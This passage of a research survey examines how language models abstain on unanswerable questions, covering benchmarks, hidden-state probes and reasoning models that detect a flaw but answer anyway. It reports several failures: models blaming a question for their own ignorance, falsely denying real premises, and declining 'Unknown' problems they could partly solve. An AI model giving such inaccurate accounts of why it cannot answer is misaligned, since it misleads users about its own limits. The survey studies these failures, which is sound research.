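The stale scenario comes closest to testing whether models decline unknown answers, because its questions have correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of FreshQA, chosen to fall on either side of the latest training cutoff among their models. They labeled a question as calling for abstention if its answer had changed between the two versions. This label is right for a model trained up to that cutoff but less reliable for models with earlier cutoffs. If an answer changed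 in mid-2024, a model trained only on text from 2023 cannot know the new answer, but the benchmark labels the question as one it should answer.

High recall on stale questions also may not show that a model can tell which answers have changed. The judge counts an answer as an abstention if it comes with a warning that the model's information may be out of date. For example, when asked for the viewers' score of a television series, Qwen2.5 32B began by saying that its last update was in September 2023. A model could get perfect recall by adding such a warning to every answer about current affairs.

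### Newer models

Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on one dataset from each scenario. The table gives the newer models' abstention recall.

| Dataset | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Unknowns (no known answer) | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| BBQ (ambiguous descriptions of people) | 100% | 84% | 96% |
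| KUQ, controversial questions (subjective) | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| UMWP (missing context) | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| (QA)² (false premise) | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| FreshQA (stale) | 73% | 36% | 20% |

The percentages come from only 14 to 56 unanswerable questions per dataset, so most differences between the models could be due to chance. The broad pattern is still informative. All three models missed at least a third of the false premises and nearly a third or more of the mathematics problems with missing information, but they mostly did well on questions with no known answer. Each model did better than the other two on at least one dataset.

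Pan, Zhao and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's low recall on FreshQA to overconfidence, but the model may have been penalized for some correct answers. The Inspect Evals instructions for AbstentionBench call for two versions of FreshQA, one from before the tested model's training cutoff and one from after it. With the original versions from late 2024, a newer model could know the updated answer and give it correctly, and the benchmark would still count this as a failure to abstain.

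These three models date from late 2025 and have successors. The reasoning models that Tsvilodub and colleagues compared are also recent, but they have at most 32 billion parameters. Neither study shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would do on the full benchmark, although separate tests with nonsense questions cover some models from 2026.

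## Signals of answerability and of correctness inside models

A model that names a linguist as the inventor of the lightbulb may have missed the false premise, or it may have detected a problem and answered anyway. The written answer is the same in both cases, so researchers have looked inside models for a signal of whether a question has an answer and a signal of whether the model's own answer is correct. If a single signal indicated both, one ability could be enough for a model to decline both unanswerable questions and questions whose answers it does not know.

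### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two measures that later studies still use. The Anthropic study used models of up to 52 billion parameters.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct. After answering a question, the model sees the question and its answer again with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and P(True) is the probability it gives to option A. Without worked examples, most values were close to 50%. The measure improved when the model saw examples, and on short-answer tasks it improved further when the model also saw several of its other attempts at the question. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were correct much more often than its answers overall.

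P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it on trivia questions that the model had already answered 30 times each. If 20 of the answers to a question were right, the training data included 20 copies of that question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know".

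On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the model usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, its AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing short programs, 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on completing stories. The value of P(IK) also rose, as it should, when the model received a document relevant to the question.

Both measures estimate correctness, but neither shows why a model is likely to fail. P(IK) should be low for the lightbulb question, because no linguist's name is correct, and also for the Schlingensief question if the model doesn't know his occupation. Kadavath and colleagues also worried that P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is for models in general. They compared two similarly capable models trained on different text and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's,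 so at least part of the signal is specific to the model.

### Answerability in hidden states

A hidden state is the set of activations that a model computes at one layer for one token. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hidden states carry information about answerability even when the model answers confidently. Each question came with a passage, which for unanswerable questions looked relevant but lacked the answer. These questions are unanswerable only if the model must rely on the passage.

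Three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters rarely declined unanswerable questions under an ordinary prompt, with F1 for declining from 6% to 46% across three datasets. Slobodkin and colleagues trained probes to detect these questions from the last layer's hidden state for the first token of each response. With 800 training examples per dataset, the probes reached an F1 between 75% and 90%. Probes on the first layer, which represents words without their context, scored below 50%.

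A hint in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable changed the models' behavior far more than it changed this signal. On a set of Google queries, Flan-T5's F1 for declining rose from 5.7% to 85.6%, while the probe's F1 went from 86.1% to 86.2%. The hint made the model use information it already had. It also lowered the models' scores on answerable questions by about 8% on average.

To check whether models use this information, Slobodkin and colleagues altered one model's hidden states so that no linear classifier could read answerability from them. The model's F1 for declining fell from 50% to 31%, so the model had been using at least some of what they removed.

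Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a simpler signal. A hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each of its numbers. They averaged the hidden states for unanswerable questions, did the same for answerable ones, and subtracted the second average from the first:

**v** = mean(**h** for unanswerable questions) − mean(**h** for answerable questions)

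The resulting direction points from answerable questions to unanswerable ones. They computed one for every layer and for several token positions, added each to the model's activations, and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". A new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

This score had an average F1 of 84% in Llama 3 8B and 82% in Gemma 3 12B on new questions from the dataset used to find the direction. Ordinary probes did slightly better, at 87% and 88%. On other datasets, the probes' recall for unanswerable questions dropped by 30%, compared with only 7% for the directions, so the probes had probably learned more patterns specific to one dataset. The directions also worked fairly well on SelfAware, which has no passages, unlike all the datasets above, with an F1 of 71% to 79%. On CREPE they reached only 59% to 62%.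 Both results required a new threshold for each dataset.

Adding the direction at double strength made the models decline 96.8% of the unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of the answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction affects abstention, but it may control the models' willingness to decline rather than represent answerability, especially as Lavi and colleagues chose it for its effect on abstention.

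Hidden states may also represent different kinds of unanswerable question differently. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six recent models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems with missing information transferred to another such set (AUROC 0.77 to 0.97), as did probes between two sets of questions with passages (0.77 to 0.90). But probes trained on SelfAware were nearly perfect on SelfAware itself and close to chance on one of the mathematics sets (0.46 to 0.57).

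This could mean that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "information is missing". Alternatively, the SelfAware probes may have learned the wording of the dataset's questions, which is enough to predict most of the labels. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that wording could predict, transfer to the mathematics problems rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They conclude that the question is unresolved.

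### Correct, wrong and unanswerable questions

None of these studies compares answerability and correctness on the same questions. Wagner does so with SelfAware and five models from three families. Each model answered about 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions in a few words. Wagner sorted the questions into answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones.

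For each question, Wagner recorded output data and hidden data. The output data were answer confidence and the spread of the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer. The hidden data were the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it began to answer. Wagner then used simple classifiers of the same type to predict each property from each kind of data. The table gives their AUROCs on questions held back for testing.

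| Data used → property predicted | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output → correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Output → answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state → correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state → answerability | 0.97–0.99 in all five models | | | | |

The output data predicted correctness fairly well in four of the five models but predicted answerability poorly in all five. Hidden states predicted answerability almost perfectly, and they also predicted correctness well in the three larger models.

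The three groups' average scores for Gemma 2 2B show the pattern more clearly. On each scale, 0 is roughly the overall average and 1 is one standard deviation.

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability, from the hidden state | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

On answerable questions, the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. It was about as confident in its answers to unanswerable questions as in those wrong answers. The answerability score was similar for the correct and wrong answers, but far lower for unanswerable questions.

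The other four models had a similar pattern. In every model, the confidence gap between wrongly answered and unanswerable questions was at most 35% of the gap between correctly and wrongly answered ones. The gap in answerability score between correctly and wrongly answered questions was at most 7% of the gap between wrongly answered and unanswerable ones.

A developer who sets a single threshold on answer confidence will block many wrong answers but can't tell which questions are unanswerable. A threshold on the answerability score blocks unanswerable questions but lets through wrong answers to answerable ones.

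### Tests of the pattern

Wagner retrained the classifier on only correctly answered and unanswerable questions, to test whether it had grouped correct and wrong answers together because its training data labeled both "answerable". The retrained classifier still separated wrongly answered questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98, but separated correct from wrong answers at only 0.60 to 0.70, so the shared label did not cause the grouping.

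Wording could still explain this result. A classifier that recognized only the distinctive style of SelfAware's unanswerable questions would also group correct and wrong answers together and separate them from unanswerable questions. Removing the wrong answers from the training data can't rule this out, because the difference in style remains.

Wagner next tested questions that put the names of real and invented countries into a fixed template. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested, a classifier trained on SelfAware separated the real countries from the invented ones with an AUROC of 0.76, and one trained on the countries reached 0.64 on SelfAware. The two sets share little wording, so some of the signal does not depend on style. But answer confidence reached 0.90 on the countries, because the model was less confident when the name was invented. Answer confidence can therefore detect some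 unanswerable questions, but it fails when the model readily produces a fluent answer, as it might with "Thomas Edison" for the lightbulb question.

CREPE is a harder test, because its sound and false-premise questions differ much less in wording. Wagner used 500 of each. The table compares AUROCs for answerability across the five models, including those from simply asking the models about the question or their answer.

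| Basis of the prediction | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| The question's words alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Output data | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking whether the model can answer correctly, a form of P(IK) | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether its answer is true, or P(True) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking whether the question has a false premise | not reported | 0.43–0.67 |
| Hidden state, trained classifier | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
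| Hidden state, difference of averages | not reported | 0.74–0.78 |

Much of the near-perfect result on SelfAware therefore does not carry over to real false premises. Some of the drop may come from CREPE's debatable labels. Hidden states still did better than the models' output, their replies to direct questions, or wording alone. Classifiers trained on SelfAware reached 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, close to those trained on CREPE itself, which suggests the two datasets share a moderate signal.

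However, CREPE tests only half of the L-shaped pattern, because its questions need long explanations that Wagner couldn't automatically mark as correct or wrong. The finding that correct and wrong answers group together on the answerability score is therefore based on SelfAware alone.

### Using both signals

If the two signals carry different information, a rule that uses both should do better than a rule that uses only one. Wagner tested a rule under which the model answers only if its answerability score and its answer confidence each pass a threshold. Wagner required that the model answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions it would get wrong. Wagner set the thresholds on one group of questions and used a second group to check, with 90% confidence, that the true rates were within both limits.

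A third group showed the rule's coverage, the share of the model's correct answers that the rule let through. The table gives coverage for the two models in which the two-threshold rule met both limits.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence only | 31% | 41%, but failed a limit |
| Answerability only | 44% | 35% |
| Both thresholds | 75% | 47% |
| One score learned from both signals | 81% | 47%, but failed a limit |

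For Llama, using both signals let through far more correct answers than using either one alone. The learned score did slightly better than separate thresholds, but it doesn't let a developer control the two kinds of mistake separately. Wagner writes that only the two-threshold rule met both limits with the 14-billion-parameter model, but the detailed results show that the answerability threshold alone also met them.

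These percentages come from only 16 correct answers for Llama and 17 for Qwen, so the difference between 75% and 81% is one answer. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the Llama data, the two-threshold rule met the limits in 68 of them and its average coverage was 59%. For the three smaller models, the rule met the limits in only 18 to 32 splits.

The answerability signal was weaker on CREPE, so such a rule led models to decline many sound questions. Four of the models could limit their answers to 15% of the false-premise questions only by declining at least three quarters of the sound ones.

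Wagner also used the signal to decide when to tell a model to challenge a premise. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each answered 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE. With an ordinary prompt, neither model explicitly challenged any false premise. Wagner then added an instruction to point out false assumptions for every question, for a random 35%, or for the 35% that a probe rated least answerable.

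| When the model got the instruction | Llama: false premises challenged | Llama: sound premises challenged | Qwen: false | Qwen: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The instruction mostly made the models challenge premises more often. Qwen challenged sound premises as often as false ones. The probe made the challenges more selective, but it missed more than half of the false premises.

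Half the questions in this test had false premises. If only 13% did, as in the small sample of real chats, most of Llama's challenges would be mistaken even with the probe. Llama can also be right to challenge a premise but give the wrong correction. An automated check confirmed the correction in only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises, though it may have missed some correct ones that were worded differently.

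### Detecting a problem and answering anyway

A signal can be present in a model without changing its answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model tested on whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, so it was right exactly half the time. Yet a probe on one of its middle layers separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, and the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.89.

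For example, suppose a model scores "yes" 5 points higher than "no" when a conclusion is valid and 3 points higher when it is not. The size of the gap perfectly separates valid from invalid conclusions, but the model answers "yes" to both. Similarly, a model could give abstaining more weight on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, but never enough to abstain. One likely cause is training that rewards only correct answers.

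Reasoning models provide the clearest examples because they write out their intermediate steps. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems and had GPT-4o check each step of the models' reasoning for doubts about whether the problem could be solved. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often models explicitly recognized in their reasoning that information was missing, using questions that included parts of AbstentionBench.

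| Model | Study | Detected the problem | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fan and colleagues | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| s1.1 32B | Fan and colleagues | 100% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Fan and colleagues | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 14B | Gu and colleagues | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | Gu and colleagues | 52.9% | 21.1% |

All five models detected flaws in the problems far more often than they abstained. In the first study, doubts appeared on average within the first four steps. The difference between the detection and abstention rates depends partly on what counts as detection. Fan and colleagues count even a passing doubt, and some reasoning models also express doubt about sound problems, so the first three detection rates probably overstate how often the models had identified a flaw. Gu and colleagues' stricter measure is more convincing,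 and by that measure the models still abstained on only about 40% of the problems they had detected as flawed.

Much of this gap closed without training. When Gu and colleagues told the models to check first whether they had all the necessary information, abstention after detection rose to over 90%. Detection also rose, but only to 57% and 73%. Training the models to judge answerability before solving a problem raised abstention after detection to 99% or more, but the two models then answered only 92% and 95% of the sound questions, down from 100%.

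In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told five reasoning models to reply "I don't know" if a mathematics problem lacked information or was unsolvable. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems. Yet for most of the models, probes on the hidden states at the end of reasoning distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy.

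Liu and colleagues also interrupted models at several points in their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had otherwise run out of space before reaching a conclusion, it correctly abstained at one or more of these points. This somewhat overstates what the models had worked out, since each interruption gave them another chance to say "I don't know". Models also gave "I don't know" a lower probability at these points when they failed to abstain than when they succeeded, so they may often have detected that a question was unanswerable too weakly to change the outcome.

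Liu and colleagues then monitored hidden states during reasoning and intervened to encourage abstention when a problem seemed unanswerable. This raised one 8-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one point. In tests by Kamiński and colleagues, however, a probe that triggered abstention did better than the unaided model but worse than a one-line instruction to abstain when unsure.

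### The case for two abilities

The best evidence for two separate signals comes from two classifiers that Wagner trained on the same hidden states. In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier trained to tell correctly answered questions from unanswerable ones separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.70, while the one trained to predict correctness reached 0.88. The two larger Qwen models had similar gaps. Most of what these hidden states reveal about correctness therefore lies outside the answerability signal. The two smallest models had no clear gap, but their hidden states revealed little about correctness.

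SelfAware's wording limits this evidence. If the first classifier mainly detects style, the comparison shows only that style and correctness differ, which is already accepted. The samples are also small. Each model gave between about 36 and 63 correct answers in total, and only some of these were in the test data. For Qwen2.5 3B, the AUROC for reading correctness from the hidden state could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.75.

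The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the pattern may weaken in larger ones. With the classifier trained without wrong answers, the average wrong answer scored 85% of the way from the unanswerable group to the correct group in the smallest model. That figure fell with each increase in size, to 71% in the largest. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but if the decline continued, wrong answers in larger models would score increasingly close to unanswerable questions.

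Another of Wagner's experiments casts doubt on the neat division between the two signals. It used simple facts such as capital cities, and included countries such as Nauru that a small model probably knows little about. Internal signals separated the unfamiliar cases from the familiar ones with AUROCs of 0.80 to 1.00, while output uncertainty was near or below chance, at 0.42 to 0.55. Wagner counts the unfamiliar cases as failures of answerability, but Nauru's seat of government is a matter of record, so questions about it are answerable unknowns. The internal signals therefore detected missing knowledge that output uncertainty did not reveal. A general signal that the model lacks support for an answer could explain both this result and some of the results on unanswerable questions.

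Wagner's evidence is also correlational, since none of these experiments changed a signal and measured the effect on the model's answers. Slobodkin and colleagues and Lavi and colleagues did intervene, but only on questions whose passages lacked the answer, so they didn't test false premises or facts missing from a model's training. A more direct test would suppress the answerability signal in a model that declines both the lightbulb question and the Schlingensief question. If the model then named a linguist but still declined to state Schlingensief's occupation because it was unknown, that would be good evidence that the two kinds of abstention depend on different signals.

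## Whether models can tell which kind of ignorance they face

A model could have separate signals for faulty questions and for missing answers and still give the wrong reason for declining. It might call the question about Schlingensief's occupation too vague, or offer to look up which linguist invented the lightbulb. Giving the right reason is therefore a separate ability from abstaining, and most tests would count both replies as abstentions even though each would mislead the user.

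Why a model can't answer a question determines what it should do next. If an owner doesn't give their dog's weight, the model should ask for it, since no web search will find it. If the model doesn't know Schlingensief's occupation, it should search, since the user evidently doesn't know it either. A single confidence score is a poor guide to this choice. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared methods of measuring uncertainty on questions that models might fail for different reasons, such as a gap in knowledge or ambiguous wording. No method handled every reason reliably.

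Some tests already score the reason a model gives for not answering a faulty question. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, includes problems that reviewers had rejected as flawed. A model has to point out that such a problem has no well-defined answer, and a refusal that ignores the mathematics counts as wrong. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) also separates refusals from correct judgments that a problem is unsolvable. A test of whether models confuse faulty questions with their own limits also has to score the reasons they give for not answering sound questions that are too hard for them.

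Even a model that can name the reason may not act on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could recognize ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but almost always answered when simply given the question. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Some evidence also suggests that models represent the reason internally. *U-Space* (2026) computed the average difference between Qwen3.5's activations for 12 ambiguous prompts and for clear versions of the same prompts. This difference translated into words such as "ambiguous" and "several kinds".

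### How UA-Bench scores the reason

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduces UA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 3,500 questions from six datasets.

| Type of task | Questions with answers | Questions without answers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | GAIA, MuSiQue | SelfAware (unanswerable questions only) |
| Reasoning | OlympiadBench (mathematics) | GSM8K-MiP, MATH-MiP |

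GAIA and MuSiQue questions require several facts and normally a search, but here the models had to answer from memory. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level problems. The two "MiP" ("missing premise") datasets are Fan and colleagues' mathematics problems with information removed.

Ren and colleagues told each model to reason step by step and then finish in one of three ways. It should give an answer if it was very confident. It should reply "Model Uncertain" if the question had a single correct answer that it couldn't reliably produce without tools. It should reply "Data Uncertain" if the question was too underspecified or ambiguous to settle even with complete knowledge and perfect reasoning.

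In UA-Bench, "Model Uncertain" is the right label for any answerable question that the model fails to answer correctly, so the set of these questions varies by model.

There are two scores. DU-F1 measures how well a model picks out faulty questions. Let *a* be the share of unanswerable questions that it labels "Data Uncertain", and *b* the share of its failures on answerable questions that it labels the same way. Precision is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and recall is *a*, which gives

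DU-F1 = 2*a* / (1 + *a* + *b*)

MU-F1 measures how well a model recognizes its own limits. Let *c* be the share of its failures that it labels "Model Uncertain", and *d* the share of unanswerable questions that it labels the same way. Then

MU-F1 = 2*c* / (1 + *c* + *d*)

Calculating precision from shares instead of counts keeps the larger group of questions from dominating the result. Suppose a model gives the label "Data Uncertain" to 800 of 1,000 unanswerable questions and to 50 of its 100 failures. Its precision would be 94% if calculated from counts, even though it wrongly attributed half of its failures to the question. Using shares lowers the precision to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62%.

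A model that labeled every question "Data Uncertain" would have a DU-F1 of 67%, so a score of about 70% is not impressive by itself. MU-F1 can also overstate performance, because the failures include answerable questions that the model declined. The model gets credit for admitting a limit on these questions even if it could have answered them.

### Results on UA-Bench

Ren and colleagues tested 18 models, counting thinking and ordinary versions separately. Thinking versions reason at length before they answer. The table gives the results, in percent, for 11 of the 18.

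| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | DU-F1 | MU-F1 | Reasoning: accuracy | DU-F1 | MU-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 | 89.8 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 38.1 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, thinking | 2.4 | 69.8 | 48.9 | 76.6 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, thinking | 17.3 | 72.0 | 48.5 | 81.3 | 54.7 | 62.4 |
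| Qwen3-8B | 5.4 | 69.8 | 4.0 | 53.9 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 5.3 | 60.8 | 35.6 | 77.7 | 47.4 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.0 | 74.0 | 55.2 | 52.4 | 76.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 8.8 | 73.1 | 65.0 | 80.4 | 62.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 14.4 | 67.9 | 40.5 | 80.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

On knowledge tasks, all 18 models did better on faulty questions than on questions beyond their own limits. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 72.0 on faulty questions and 29.0 on questions beyond its limits. Some of this gap may come from the distinctive style of SelfAware's unanswerable questions. On reasoning tasks, six of the 18 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, did better on questions beyond their limits.

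The labels are also debatable for some of SelfAware's questions. "Will we ever discover alien life?" is neither underspecified nor ambiguous, and it has a single correct answer in principle, which fits the instructions for "Model Uncertain". But UA-Bench accepts only "Data Uncertain", because nobody can answer it now. Questions without a scientific consensus make up about a quarter of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so some of the models' apparent confusion about why they can't answer may come from the instructions.

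The largest contrast is between the two versions of Qwen3-235B. On reasoning tasks, the ordinary version scored 84.8 on MU-F1, which measures how well a model recognizes its own limits. The thinking version scored 0.0, although its accuracy was almost the same, and never labeled any of its failures "Model Uncertain". MU-F1 on reasoning tasks was lower with thinking in all five pairs of Qwen3 models, but on knowledge tasks it was higher in three of the five.

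Ren and colleagues also tried a prompt that offered only "I don't know". On GAIA, the two models they compared declined about as often with this prompt as when they had to give a reason by choosing between the two labels. This suggests that a model can decide to abstain without identifying the right reason.

### Blame and overconfidence

Ren and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning makes models expect more strongly that a solution exists, and that models tend to call the question faulty when they fail to solve it. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because a model that expects a solution should be less likely to call the question faulty and more likely to give a confident wrong answer.

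Reading the responses did reveal cases where models blamed the question for their own lack of knowledge. One question asks for the text of a joke that someone removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. The answer is in the page's history, but models that didn't know it often called the question "vague" or "unverifiable". Models also made the opposite mistake. One problem asks for the total amount of chocolate Marissa and Ruiz make, but gives only Marissa's amount relative to Ruiz's. Models often set up equations with unknown amounts and then blamed their own inability to solve them.

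Ren and colleagues don't report how common each mistake was, and a low MU-F1 doesn't reveal it. Suppose two models each fail on 100 answerable questions and label 10 of them "Model Uncertain". The first gives overconfident wrong answers to the remaining 90, while the second calls them unanswerable. If neither model labels any unanswerable questions "Model Uncertain", both have an MU-F1 of 18%.

Combining the two scores narrows the possible breakdown of a model's failures. The formulas imply that Gemini 3 Flash admitted its limits on 17% to 24% of its failures in knowledge tasks. It could have blamed the question for anywhere from 0% to 78% of them, and the rest were confident wrong answers. For the thinking version of Qwen3-235B on reasoning tasks, the share blamed on the question could be anywhere from 0% to 94%. Some models clearly blamed the question for less than half of their failures.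 GPT-5 mini admitted its limits on at least 81% of its reasoning failures, so it blamed the question for at most 19%.

### Adding an "Unknown" option

A more direct approach is to ask a model why it abstained. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 logic problems in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. Each problem gave some facts and a conclusion, and the model had to judge whether the conclusion was true or false. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered the problems with and without "Unknown" as a third option. The facts were always enough to decide, so "Unknown" was always wrong.

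Adding the option lowered average accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, from about 79% to 60%, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions with four options, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Ling and colleagues then took the problems on which a model had chosen "Unknown", removed that option, and made the model choose between true and false. It was right about 66% of the time. In a separate test, they asked the model whether it had chosen "Unknown" because the problem was too difficult or objectively unanswerable. The models answered "unanswerable" in 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Ling and colleagues conclude that models can often answer these problems but respond that they can't.

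The 66% figure is only modestly better than the 50% that guessing would give. If a model can solve a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. An accuracy of 66% implies that *k* is about 32%, as Ling and colleagues calculate, so there is no evidence that the models could solve the other two thirds. GPT-5.4-nano scored 52.5% on one of the two datasets, hardly better than chance.

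Even the 32% may be too high. The models had a second attempt, with a prompt that told them to pay more attention and that the problem could be "reasoned out". Removing the third option also gave them new information, since it implied that each conclusion was either true or false.

One problem shows why this information matters. Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, and either a human or a phone. All employees are wage earners, and all wage earners are human. The conclusion to judge is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. This is false because Jack must be human and so cannot be a phone.

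When given a third option, called "Uncertain" in that dataset, GPT-5.4-nano chose it, reasoning that the facts didn't imply that Jack was an iPhone. That was true, but the model had missed the step that ruled the conclusion out. Without the third option it answered "False", which it could have reached just by noticing that the conclusion didn't follow. Ling and colleagues present this as a case in which the reasoning reached the right answer and only the final response was wrong. It looks more like a failure of reasoning that the two-option version hides.

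The wording of the follow-up question about reasons is a further problem. The model could answer either that it had been "unable to work out the answer and gave up" or that the information was "genuinely insufficient". In one dataset, the original instructions were to classify each conclusion as "true, false, or undetermined", with "Unknown" as the third option. A model that chose "Unknown" had therefore already judged the information insufficient, and it only repeated that judgment in the follow-up. Neither follow-up answer fits a model that looked for a proof, found none and wrongly concluded that none existed.

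Ling and colleagues asked the models for reasons only when "Unknown" was the wrong answer. On problems where "Unknown" was right, the models chose it 85.1% of the time. A reason that models gave equally often for right and wrong choices of "Unknown" would not help distinguish the right choices from the wrong ones.

When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean", the models chose these nearly as often. The instructions still mentioned a third possible verdict, so a model that judged a conclusion undetermined could only say so by choosing the unrelated word. One model explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a "placeholder for uncertainty". The result therefore doesn't show that any extra option leads models to abstain.

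Ling and colleagues also acknowledge that the models, which a partner company ran on its own hardware, performed very differently from the public versions. The figures may therefore not apply to the public models with the same names.

They also suggest that the confusion may come from training, where a model can give the same response whether a question is unanswerable or merely too hard, and earns the same reward for both. The model would then learn when to abstain without learning to tell the two reasons apart.

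### Denying that a real thing exists

In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models how many armor points copper horse armor provides in the video game *Minecraft*. The answer is four, but the armor first appeared in the game's online wiki in July 2025. The models received wiki pages from March 2025 or earlier, which describe only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

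Gemma 4 31B replied that the pages didn't contain the answer and that it would need to know whether copper horse armor existed. The thinking version of Qwen3 32B said the armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. Without the wiki pages, Llama 3.3 70B made up an answer of 8 points. Only the first reply states that the model lacks the information. The second wrongly denies the question's premise.

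DeclineCraft, which came out in October 2026, has 300 questions about recent additions to the game and 700 about older content. The questions about recent additions have correct answers that the models had no way of knowing, so they are answerable unknowns, although Thakur and colleagues call them unanswerable. Models answered in their own words, which avoids the forced choice in the "Unknown" experiments, but the prompt did suggest a sentence for admitting ignorance.

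When 27 models answered these questions without documents, they denied the premise in 32.4% of replies and admitted ignorance in only 17.1%. Some of the models were tested both with and without thinking. Another model sorted the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70.

Thinking made models falsely deny a question's premise more often. Thakur and colleagues ran 13 models on the same questions with thinking on and off, without documents. Turning thinking on changed 372 admissions of ignorance into premise denials and 51 premise denials into admissions. Of the admissions that disappeared, 54.6% became denials and the rest became attempted answers.

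Whether thinking reduced abstention depends on how one counts the denials.

| Effect of turning thinking on, without documents | Only admissions of ignorance count | Premise denials count too |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in abstention | −14 points | +1.9 points |
| Models with a significant fall | 8 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Models with a significant rise | 0 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

If denials count as abstentions, as they do in most tests of false premises, thinking hardly changed how often the models abstained. It mainly changed the reason they gave, from their own lack of knowledge to a fault in the question, a change that a test scoring only abstention would not have detected.

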